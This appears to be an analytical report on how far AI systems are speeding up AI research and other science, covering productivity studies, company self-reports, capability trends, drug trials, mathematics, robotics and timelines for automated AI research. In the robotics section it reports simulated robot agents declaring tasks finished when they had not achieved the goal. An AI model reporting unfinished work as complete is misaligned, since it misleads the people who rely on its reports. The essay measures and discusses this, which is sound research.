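| AI does the coding and analysis 50 times as fast | 55.9 days | 1.8 |
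| AI makes the decisions 10 times as fast, and equally well | 42.4 days | 2.4 |
| Better planning halves the time spent on experiments | 27.4 days | 3.6 |
| Better tools halve the checking | 22.4 days | 4.5 |

Removing a bottleneck speeds up the cycle more when the others are already gone. Halving the experiments first would have made the cycle only 1.18 times as fast, but halving them as the third change makes it 1.55 times as fast. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then larger ones from improvements of the same size. In the last row, experiments and checking take 20 of the remaining 22.4 days, so making the AI workers think faster would save at most the other 2.4.

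## Checking the calculation against measured speed-ups

If AI workers already speed up AI research, staff should produce more code and finish more tasks, those tasks should yield more useful research results, and new models should improve faster than they would have without AI. The compression claim is about how fast models improve, but most published figures are about code and finished tasks, because companies can count those automatically.

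A large gain at one step can shrink or vanish at the next. If a team writes five times as much code but its reviewers can check only twice as much, it can release at most twice as much reviewed code. The extra work may also be less useful. A researcher who takes an hour to make a chart makes only the ones she needs. If an agent makes one in a minute, she may ask for twenty, look at three, and learn little more than before.

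### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when private AI use was less likely. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check whether developers adopt new tools when they are about to get busy.

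The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the need for people to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so the two are strong complements. In the formula from the previous section, with equal weights and human effort held fixed, doubling the AI output would raise the result by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

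The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The 30% isn't an estimate for AI companies, because the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A researcher can also start using a better training script the same day, without going through a marketplace. But an AI company still has to check its code, and human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

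*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because there were also more pull requests, roughly nine times as many went through without human review. AI reviewed about 84% of all pull requests, up from 19%, and human approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

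The company therefore kept up mainly by letting work bypass its human reviewers. This may have been sensible, since developers cancelled earlier changes 1.4 times as often as before while submitting 1.8 times as many, so there was no obvious surge in bad code. But people cancel only the changes they know to be faulty, and less review makes faults harder to find. AI review may not make the volume easier to handle. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up.

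The best-known randomised trial is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks done by experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but some developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the benefit.

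Technical workers later surveyed by METR in May 2026 estimated their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold (Cunningham and colleagues). The tools had improved a lot since the trial, so some gain is likely, but its size is much less certain because people had already misjudged even the direction of the effect once.

### What AI companies report about themselves

There is almost no independent evidence from inside the leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, says that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Every figure in the following table comes from the company it describes.

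| Company and measure | Reported change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Code |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Code |
| Anthropic: speed-up that Claude achieves on a piece of training code | About 3-fold to about 52-fold | Finished tasks |
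| Anthropic: share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Finished tasks |
| OpenAI: success on delegated research tasks of two to four hours | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | Finished tasks |
| Anthropic: how often Claude makes a better research decision than a person | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Research judgement |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used to run coding agents | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | Spending on AI workers |

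An 80% share of the code would mean a fivefold gain if the company needed all the code and people wrote as much as before, since people write only a fifth of it. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. The eightfold rise in lines per engineer is a weak measure of productivity for the same reason. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, a 17-fold rise in lines came with 30% more releases.

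The training-code result is more impressive, because the code has to run faster for a model to score well. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a company that has spent years tuning its main training code can't expect another 52-fold gain from it. Models are also much weaker at debugging, and an unsolved bug can stop an experiment however fast the code is. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

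Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic tries to measure this more directly with an index of research that Claude leads, meaning work it does with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders would need to check a sample of the ratings before relying on the exact percentage. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March, not February, which hardly affects the result.

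Suppose the 26% is accurate. If Claude did this work instantly and people moved to the remaining 74%, the company would finish the same research 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. It could also be much smaller. If staff do 74 units of work as before and Claude adds 26 units that nobody would have paid a person to do, Claude leads 26% of the research without saving anyone time. Anthropic could help resolve this uncertainty by reporting how much of the work Claude leads was already on the company's research plan.

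OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research gave a figure of 3.1 workdays of agent work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) adds that OpenAI set and defined the goal, measured the results and graded itself, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also reported that every category of research activity had increased since the start of the year. This is weak evidence of a speed-up, because hiring researchers and buying chips would increase activity even without better AI.

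Naam read OpenAI's September charts as showing flat performance on real research tasks. In the November figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which makes his reading hard to defend unless researchers had mainly learned which tasks to delegate. The new figures don't undermine his wider point that rising test scores had not yet produced an obvious acceleration in AI progress.

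### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a reliable measure of staff productivity would not show how much faster AI progress becomes. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their productivity, but the company said that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double if AI in effect made staff work about five times as fast, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

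The following table shows how much this disagreement matters if the pace of progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to a fixed power. The power is set separately for each source, so that the source's productivity figure doubles the pace.

| Staff productivity | Pace if doubling takes 40-fold (Anthropic) | Pace if it takes 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | Pace if it takes 5-fold (Redwood Research) |
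|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 2-fold | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 4-fold | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.82 |

So a company whose staff really were four times as productive might be making progress 30% faster or 82% faster. Much of the disagreement may be about what "productivity" means. If it means every researcher does the same valuable work in a quarter of the time, the higher estimates are more plausible. If staff count everything they produce, including work they would otherwise have skipped, the fourfold figure overstates the gain even before anyone converts it into a rate of progress.

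None of the entries reaches 2, which fits Anthropic's own assessments. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. In September it again found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

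Twice the pace is also the outcome threshold that Anthropic has used, so these assessments deserve outside checking. A company has a commercial reason to describe its AI as transformative, but also a reason not to find that it has crossed a safety threshold. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they say newer systems are probably getting closer.

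### Whether models are improving faster

Epoch AI's capabilities index offers a check that doesn't depend on what companies say about their staff. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest sign of an acceleration. Epoch AI thinks the index began rising about 90% faster in early 2024, at around 15 points a year. With data to September 2026, it gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

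AI workers probably did not cause that change. In January 2025, AI was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and the index was already rising at the faster rate by the time Claude Code came out in February. The use of AI in research has grown enormously since then, but the index has kept rising at about the same rate.

However, the index can only detect a large effect. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Tripling software efficiency every year therefore adds about 7 points a year. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year over the long run, which adds another 9 to 10. The total of 16 to 17 points a year is close to what Epoch AI observes.

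If AI workers doubled the pace of software progress, the index should rise by about 22 points a year instead of 15, which would be hard to miss for long. If they made software progress 30% faster, the index would gain only about 2 extra points a year, and published estimates of the recent trend already differ by about that much. The index's growth has not sped up, which is good evidence against a sustained doubling so far but doesn't rule out a modest speed-up.

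Supporters of the compression claim can reply that the effects take time to appear. Developers take months to train and test a leading model. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so even models released that September relied largely on research from before the rise. This argument is reasonable for now, and it implies that the index should start rising faster once models built mainly during or after 2026 have come out.

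Slower growth in training compute can also hide a speed-up. If that growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the index would gain almost 4 fewer points a year. Software progress could then become about 50% faster and the trend would still look unchanged. This is hard to check because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, there is little data on training compute for models since 2024.

The opposite mistake is to credit AI workers with an improvement that came from chips. Todd says one strong result on long agent tasks is only a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. If developers can't keep increasing compute at that rate, the next models should fall back towards the old trend. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

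Even a real jump in the index might reflect progress in only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI gets rapidly better at mathematics, improving algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while progress elsewhere stays slow. Since benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to check, such a jump could look broader than it is.

### Separating AI from chips and staff

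To find out what AI workers contributed, a company has to work out how much of its progress it would have made anyway. Cunningham and colleagues do this by dividing the growth of research effort among three inputs:

*g*(effort) = *s*(staff) × *g*(staff) + *s*(experiments) × *g*(experiments) + *s*(AI) × *g*(AI)

Each *g* is a growth rate in natural logarithms, and each *s* is that input's share of research spending. "Experiments" means the compute for experiments, and "AI" means the compute for running AI workers.

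Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on AI workers. In one year its staff doubles, its compute for experiments triples and its compute for AI workers grows 30-fold. The three terms are then 0.21, 0.66 and 0.34, which add up to 1.21, so research effort has grown about 3.3-fold. Without the extra compute for AI workers, it would have grown 2.4-fold. Tripling the compute for experiments contributed almost twice as much as the 30-fold growth in compute for AI workers.

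The calculation has three weaknesses. It treats spending shares as a measure of each input's importance, which is right only if the company divides its budget well. The share spent on AI workers would also change a lot during a year of 30-fold growth. And this version counts the quantity of AI work but ignores improvements in its quality. Outsiders can't do the calculation until companies publish the share they spend on AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest supplementing it with an easy survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

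Software progress is also hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how this method can mislead when algorithms help only at large scale. In their model, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute.

If *A* and *T* both start at 1, capability is 1. If *A* rises to 3 and *T* to 4, capability rises to 12. Dividing by the fourfold growth in compute leaves a threefold gain. Under the usual method, all of that gain would count as the result of better algorithms. But if compute had stayed at 1, the better algorithms would have added nothing. An AI company could make the same mistake by crediting its AI workers with a gain they could not have produced without new chips.

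Estimates of software progress also differ by method. Among those that Cunningham and colleagues collect for language models, the lowest is a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency a year, for the first stage of training at small scale. Another estimate for that stage is 3-fold, and one that covers all of development is 10-fold, which is about twice as many doublings a year as 3-fold. Someone who compared an old estimate for the first stage with a new one for all of development could therefore wrongly conclude that the pace had doubled.

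*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside groups could track. Its most direct measure of progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train and run models at a fixed level of performance. Others cover the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Software could also record how researchers spend their time, and trials could compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks.

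Few of these indicators are very useful alone. Compute's share of spending rises if AI workers replace people, but also if the company buys more chips for experiments. The number of researchers can fall because AI does their work or because the company is short of money. The indicators are more useful together. If software efficiency starts improving twice as fast while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments grow as before, and the company is using much more compute to run AI workers, then AI is the most likely explanation. If the company runs many more AI workers but software improves no faster, the additional workers haven't yet sped up progress.

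Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to record how often AI-generated code and analyses prove faulty, and how closely people had checked them. Without these records, a company that stopped checking its work would look more productive until the faults began to interfere with later research.

### Readings that would count

An acceleration can be under way before it is easy to see. In the earlier calculation with high returns to research, the second doubling of software quality took 3.4 months instead of 4.5, a difference that irregular model releases could easily hide. Any reading should therefore cover at least two generations of models. These would be good evidence that AI workers had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress:

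- The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, measured the same way throughout, while staff and compute for experiments grow no faster than before.
- Epoch AI's index rises by 22 points a year or more, and training compute is not growing faster.
- Research teams that a company assigns to the newest AI workers at random produce twice as many improvements that go into its next model as teams without AI, with the same staff and the same compute for experiments.

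These would not be enough, however large the numbers:

- AI writes 95% of a company's code, or engineers merge 20 times as many lines.
- Staff say that they are ten times as productive, and nobody has compared their results with those of people working without AI.
- Claude leads half of Anthropic's research, but the company's models improve at the old rate.
- One model scores far above the trend after an unusually large training run.

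## Extending the estimate to science and engineering outside AI

An AI worker can often test an idea for a better training method on a small model the same day, but a biologist with an idea about a gene first has to grow the cells. Amodei, who worked in biology, says that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months or more, and experiments on people years or even decades.

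These waits limit how often a researcher can use the results of one experiment to design the next. Even if thinking took no time, a year would fit 365 one-day training runs in a row, but only 26 two-week cell experiments or two six-month animal studies. Materials science and engineering also involve waits, because somebody has to make and test each sample or prototype, and a power plant needs permission and years of construction. A speed-up measured in AI research is therefore weak evidence of how much these fields would speed up.

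Running more experiments at once reduces the waiting. Suppose a biologist wants the lowest dose at which a chemical works, out of a million closely spaced doses, and each test takes two weeks. Testing one dose at a time, and halving the range after each result, takes 20 rounds, or 40 weeks. Testing 99 doses in each round takes only three rounds, or six weeks, but it needs 297 tests instead of 20. AI workers could easily plan the larger search, but someone would still have to do about 15 times as much laboratory work.

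### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's argument in the 2024 essay starts from what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
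- **Missing data.** Cleverer analysis can't replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, trial requirements and habits slow things down. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** For example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

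He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around some of them, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals.

Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that invents measuring techniques, designs experiments, and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

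He then argues that progress in biology depends on a few major discoveries. He estimates that about one is made a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that together they arguably drive more than half of that progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

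This is the basis for his guess that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments and equipment designs need several attempts, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both imply at least 100 times the normal pace, but the longer period leaves time for the unavoidable delays before a great deal of parallel work produces results.

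Amodei's argument is weakest in the step from discoveries to overall progress. If major discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole goes 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. A full tenfold gain depends on his further claim that everything else in biology mostly follows from these discoveries.

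The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight. A researcher in 1990 would have seen thousands of odd features of bacteria, with nothing to show which one mattered. Better judgement would have saved time, but it is hard to say how many years.

He suggests that cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, but this would take much more progress than the "compressed 21st century" he describes. He notes that death rates have dropped by about 2% a year. If they kept falling at that rate, they would be 87% lower after a century, and a 95% drop would take about 148 years.

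### A drug from first idea to approval

*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical durations for each stage of drug development. Finding a candidate and testing it in the laboratory and in animals took 5.5 years, trials in people took 6.5, and the time from applying for approval to launch was 1.5. The paper doesn't separate thinking from laboratory work, so the table assumes that thinking takes up two of the first 5.5 years.

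| Years spent on | Original | Thinking 100 times as fast | Laboratory work also halved | Trials and approval also cut to one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Laboratory and animal work | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Trials in people | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 (with approval) |
| Approval | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Total | 13.5 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed-up | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

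Cutting the thinking time from two years to a week makes the drug arrive only two years sooner. The assumed split hardly matters, because even if all 5.5 years before the trials were spent thinking, the total would still be about eight years.

The last column uses Amodei's best case, in which trials and approval together take about a year. His example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(effect size)². A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients.

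Safety testing doesn't get easier in the same way. To show with 95% confidence that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company needs to test about 3,000 patients without a single case, however well the drug works. It has to follow patients for five years to find harm that takes that long to appear. The nine-month figure also excludes the long development of mRNA technology, which Amodei acknowledges lacked support for years.

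The success rate can matter more than any of this. In the Eli Lilly figures, 54 of every 100 candidates that enter trials pass the first stage, about 18 pass the second, 13 pass the third, and about 12 reach the market. The second stage has the lowest pass rate, at 34%, and is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works in patients.

Suppose a new company starts enough projects each year to put 100 candidates into trials. Its first drugs arrive after 13.5 years, and by the end of year 20 it has about 76 drugs. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the company has 99 by then. If AI instead doubles the second-stage success rate from 34% to 68% without speeding anything up, the company has 152.

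The drawback is that 37 candidates in every 100 now reach the large third-stage trials instead of 18. The gain also depends on whether AI can tell in advance which drugs will fail. AI might find the necessary facts about human disease if they are already in the literature, but if nobody has measured them, people find out by running the trial. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal tests that predict human results better, which would raise the success rate and reduce the number of attempts.

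### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be one of the first fields outside AI to speed up. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

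Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 it published. That is about 6% of all the problems posed, but the claimed solutions include 90 of the top 500 open problems in one AI-generated ranking of mathematics problems. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

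Most of the work still needs checking. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

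A person also has to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what the mathematicians intended, because the computer only checks that the conclusion follows from that statement. If someone accidentally includes two contradictory conditions, any conclusion follows and the proof passes. In October, Leech and colleagues said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for these results matched the intended ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related problem with OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the published paper, although the team's leader thinks the code contains a valid solution.

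The 372 results took about 47 days of machine reasoning at three hours each, not counting the failed attempts. If an expert needed a month to check each of the roughly 216 groups without a Lean proof, checking them all would take one person 18 years. Experts can share the work, but only a few people may be able to judge any given result. Poor writing makes the results harder to judge. A mathematician told a colleague that one paper "would have gone straight into the bin" at a journal, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

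This is strong evidence that AI can now produce new mathematics quickly, since even a high error rate would leave many real results, but it is weaker evidence that the whole field has sped up nearly as much. Mathematicians build on results they trust and understand, so a better measure of the field's speedup would be how many of the 372 they have confirmed and used in their own work a year later.

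### Biology and materials

The best-known recent claim in biology is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

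If the group is right, most of the work was already done, and Claude may have shortened only the last part. Estimating a speed-up from this case would require knowing what Claude was given, what it added, and when the group would have made the discovery without it. Without that information, the case shows at most that AI can contribute to a discovery in biology.

Materials science offers more systematic evidence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 483*, describes MatScope, a set of tests built by researchers in Shanghai and Singapore. Models had to predict how specific alloys behave under given conditions, and they succeeded 13.5% to 19% of the time. The researchers then gave some of the problems the models had failed to agents that could search for and read related papers. GPT-6 Astra's score rose only from 17.8% to 19.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 15.2% to 19.4%.

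Amodei's argument relies on AI finding connections in existing knowledge that people have missed, but in this test, access to the literature barely helped. In a separate test, models revised their forecasts as experimental results came in, and Fable's score rose from 21% to 38%. The two tests use different problems, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that new measurements helped more than further reading. Current models fall far short of powerful AI, so a better one might still find those connections.

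### Robots and laboratory hands

Running more experiments takes more physical labor. An AI workforce can direct human technicians, but the number of technicians then limits how many experiments it can run. Robots could remove that limit if AI could operate them reliably.

*WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks, such as finding a hidden object, fitting a cutting board into a narrow slot, or clearing a work area again after something had blocked it. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 tasks, or about 22%, including one whose goal was already met at the start. No system made any progress on 27 of the 59 tasks that all of them attempted.

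Understanding the scene helped little with the physical task. The systems that could answer questions in words got every answer right in 347 attempts, but made no progress on the task in 72% of those, compared with 76% of all their attempts. Systems also declared themselves finished in 279 attempts, but had achieved the goal in only 41 of them. A laboratory robot that did this would record failed experiments as completed. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a simulation with 84 tasks that include driving and flying, agents could calibrate cameras and estimate positions, but they too sometimes mistook unfinished tasks for finished ones.

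The timings show that faster thinking would help only a little. GPT-6.1 Sol took 46 minutes per task on average, and the model was running for about 15 of those minutes. With an infinitely fast model, each task would still take almost 32 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Some of the remaining time is overhead from the test software, so a better setup could allow a larger speed-up.

In some respects, WorldLeague is harder than automating laboratory work. Its robots move around furnished rooms, while a laboratory can use machines built to do one job, such as filling thousands of small wells with liquid. But WorldLeague is a simulation, so its robots don't have to deal with spilled chemicals or worn parts. In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran each system only once on each task, and when they ran Sol a second time, its score changed on 11 of the 60 tasks. The results suggest that current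 systems are far from working as general robot technicians, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a laboratory could automate a standard procedure that it repeats every day.

### Research or ordinary work

Even if AI workers sped up science, most of the economic gain might come from elsewhere. One side of this dispute, which Inference Magazine calls the view in San Francisco, expects AI to automate invention. Millions of AI researchers would multiply discoveries, and the resulting medicines, materials and machines would raise output everywhere.

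Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating work across the economy will create more value than automating research. Far more people do ordinary work than research, and economies have grown largely by giving each worker more equipment. Research jobs also require so many different skills that an AI able to do all of them could probably do much of the other work too.

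A standard model of production shows how broad automation could produce growth without new discoveries:

output = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

Here *A* is technology, *K* is equipment and *L* is labour. Doubling the equipment alone raises output by 32%, because much of the new equipment has no one to use it. If AI workers and robots can do all the labour, investment can double *L* as well, and output doubles. The economy can then use the extra output to build more of both. Inference Magazine cites a paper in which Epoch AI researchers consider growth above 30% a year "about as likely as not" once AI can do every task.

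One objection to this argument is that much of the new equipment that made workers productive was worth buying only because somebody had invented it, so counting it separately understates research's contribution. Inference Magazine doubts that either route will be so fast, because it expects experiments to slow automated research and tasks that resist automation to slow everything else. It estimates that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Three extra points a year would make an economy about a third larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, while growth of 30% a year would make it almost 14 times its starting size over the same period.

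Adoption takes time as well. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920. If discoveries now add 1% a year to output, AI makes them ten times as frequent, and each takes 15 years to come into use, annual growth would stay the same for 15 years and then be 9 percentage points higher. If AI also took over ordinary work that accounts for a fifth of all costs, at almost no expense, and the freed resources moved to other work, output would see a one-time rise of 25%, perhaps within the first decade. Broad automation would therefore show up in economic statistics before faster research did, even if research mattered more in the end.

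Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about economic value while Amodei is right about biology, because a cure for a rare disease may add very little to output. But rapid progress in biology also requires ordinary work, such as building laboratories, manufacturing doses, and recruiting and visiting patients. Automating this work would shorten a trial where too few staff are slowing it down, but not where doctors have to wait to see whether the disease comes back.

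## Judging how soon the threshold could be met

To estimate when expert-level AI workers will exist, a forecaster chooses a definition, finds a relevant measured trend, decides what value on the trend would satisfy the definition, and allows for the trend to speed up or slow down. People often share only the resulting date, so if two forecasts differ by five years, the disagreement could be about any of these choices.

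### From 16 hours to one month

Suppose the threshold is a system that can finish one month of human work, about 167 hours, and the trend is METR's time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, it reaches 167 hours 301 days after the model's release, in February 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019, it takes 663 days, until January 2028.

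An employer would want more than a 50% success rate. The same model's 80% horizon is about four hours, so requiring 80% adds two doublings, which take six months at the fast rate and 13 at the slow one.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI imply a much larger gap, 33-fold.

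| Requirement for a month-long task | Doublings needed | One every 89 days | One every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's kind of task | 3.4 | February 2027 | January 2028 |
| 80% success on METR's kind of task | 5.4 | July 2027 | February 2029 |
| 80% success, horizons 3 times shorter | 7.0 | December 2027 | January 2030 |
| 80% success, horizons 33 times shorter | 10.4 | October 2028 | November 2031 |

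The dates span almost five years, although they all start from one model. They also depend on the assumptions that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate and that the gaps between kinds of task stay the same size. The dates cover only autonomy, so a system could pass in 2027 and still cost too much to copy or be bad at choosing what to research.

Using this trend, Chan and colleagues say that tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. The trend could slow considerably and still meet that date. At 89 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would pass four years of work by July 2028, while reaching three months of work by then requires a doubling only about every five and a half months.

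In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

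The main uncertainty in a forecast based on uplift is the starting value. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. But if uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the coder would arrive two years later, in spring 2030.

The project also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Its forecasters found this agreement mildly encouraging. I give it less weight than they do, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

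### Whether the pace has already changed

All these calculations assume a steady trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the trend has steepened. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of Epoch AI's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

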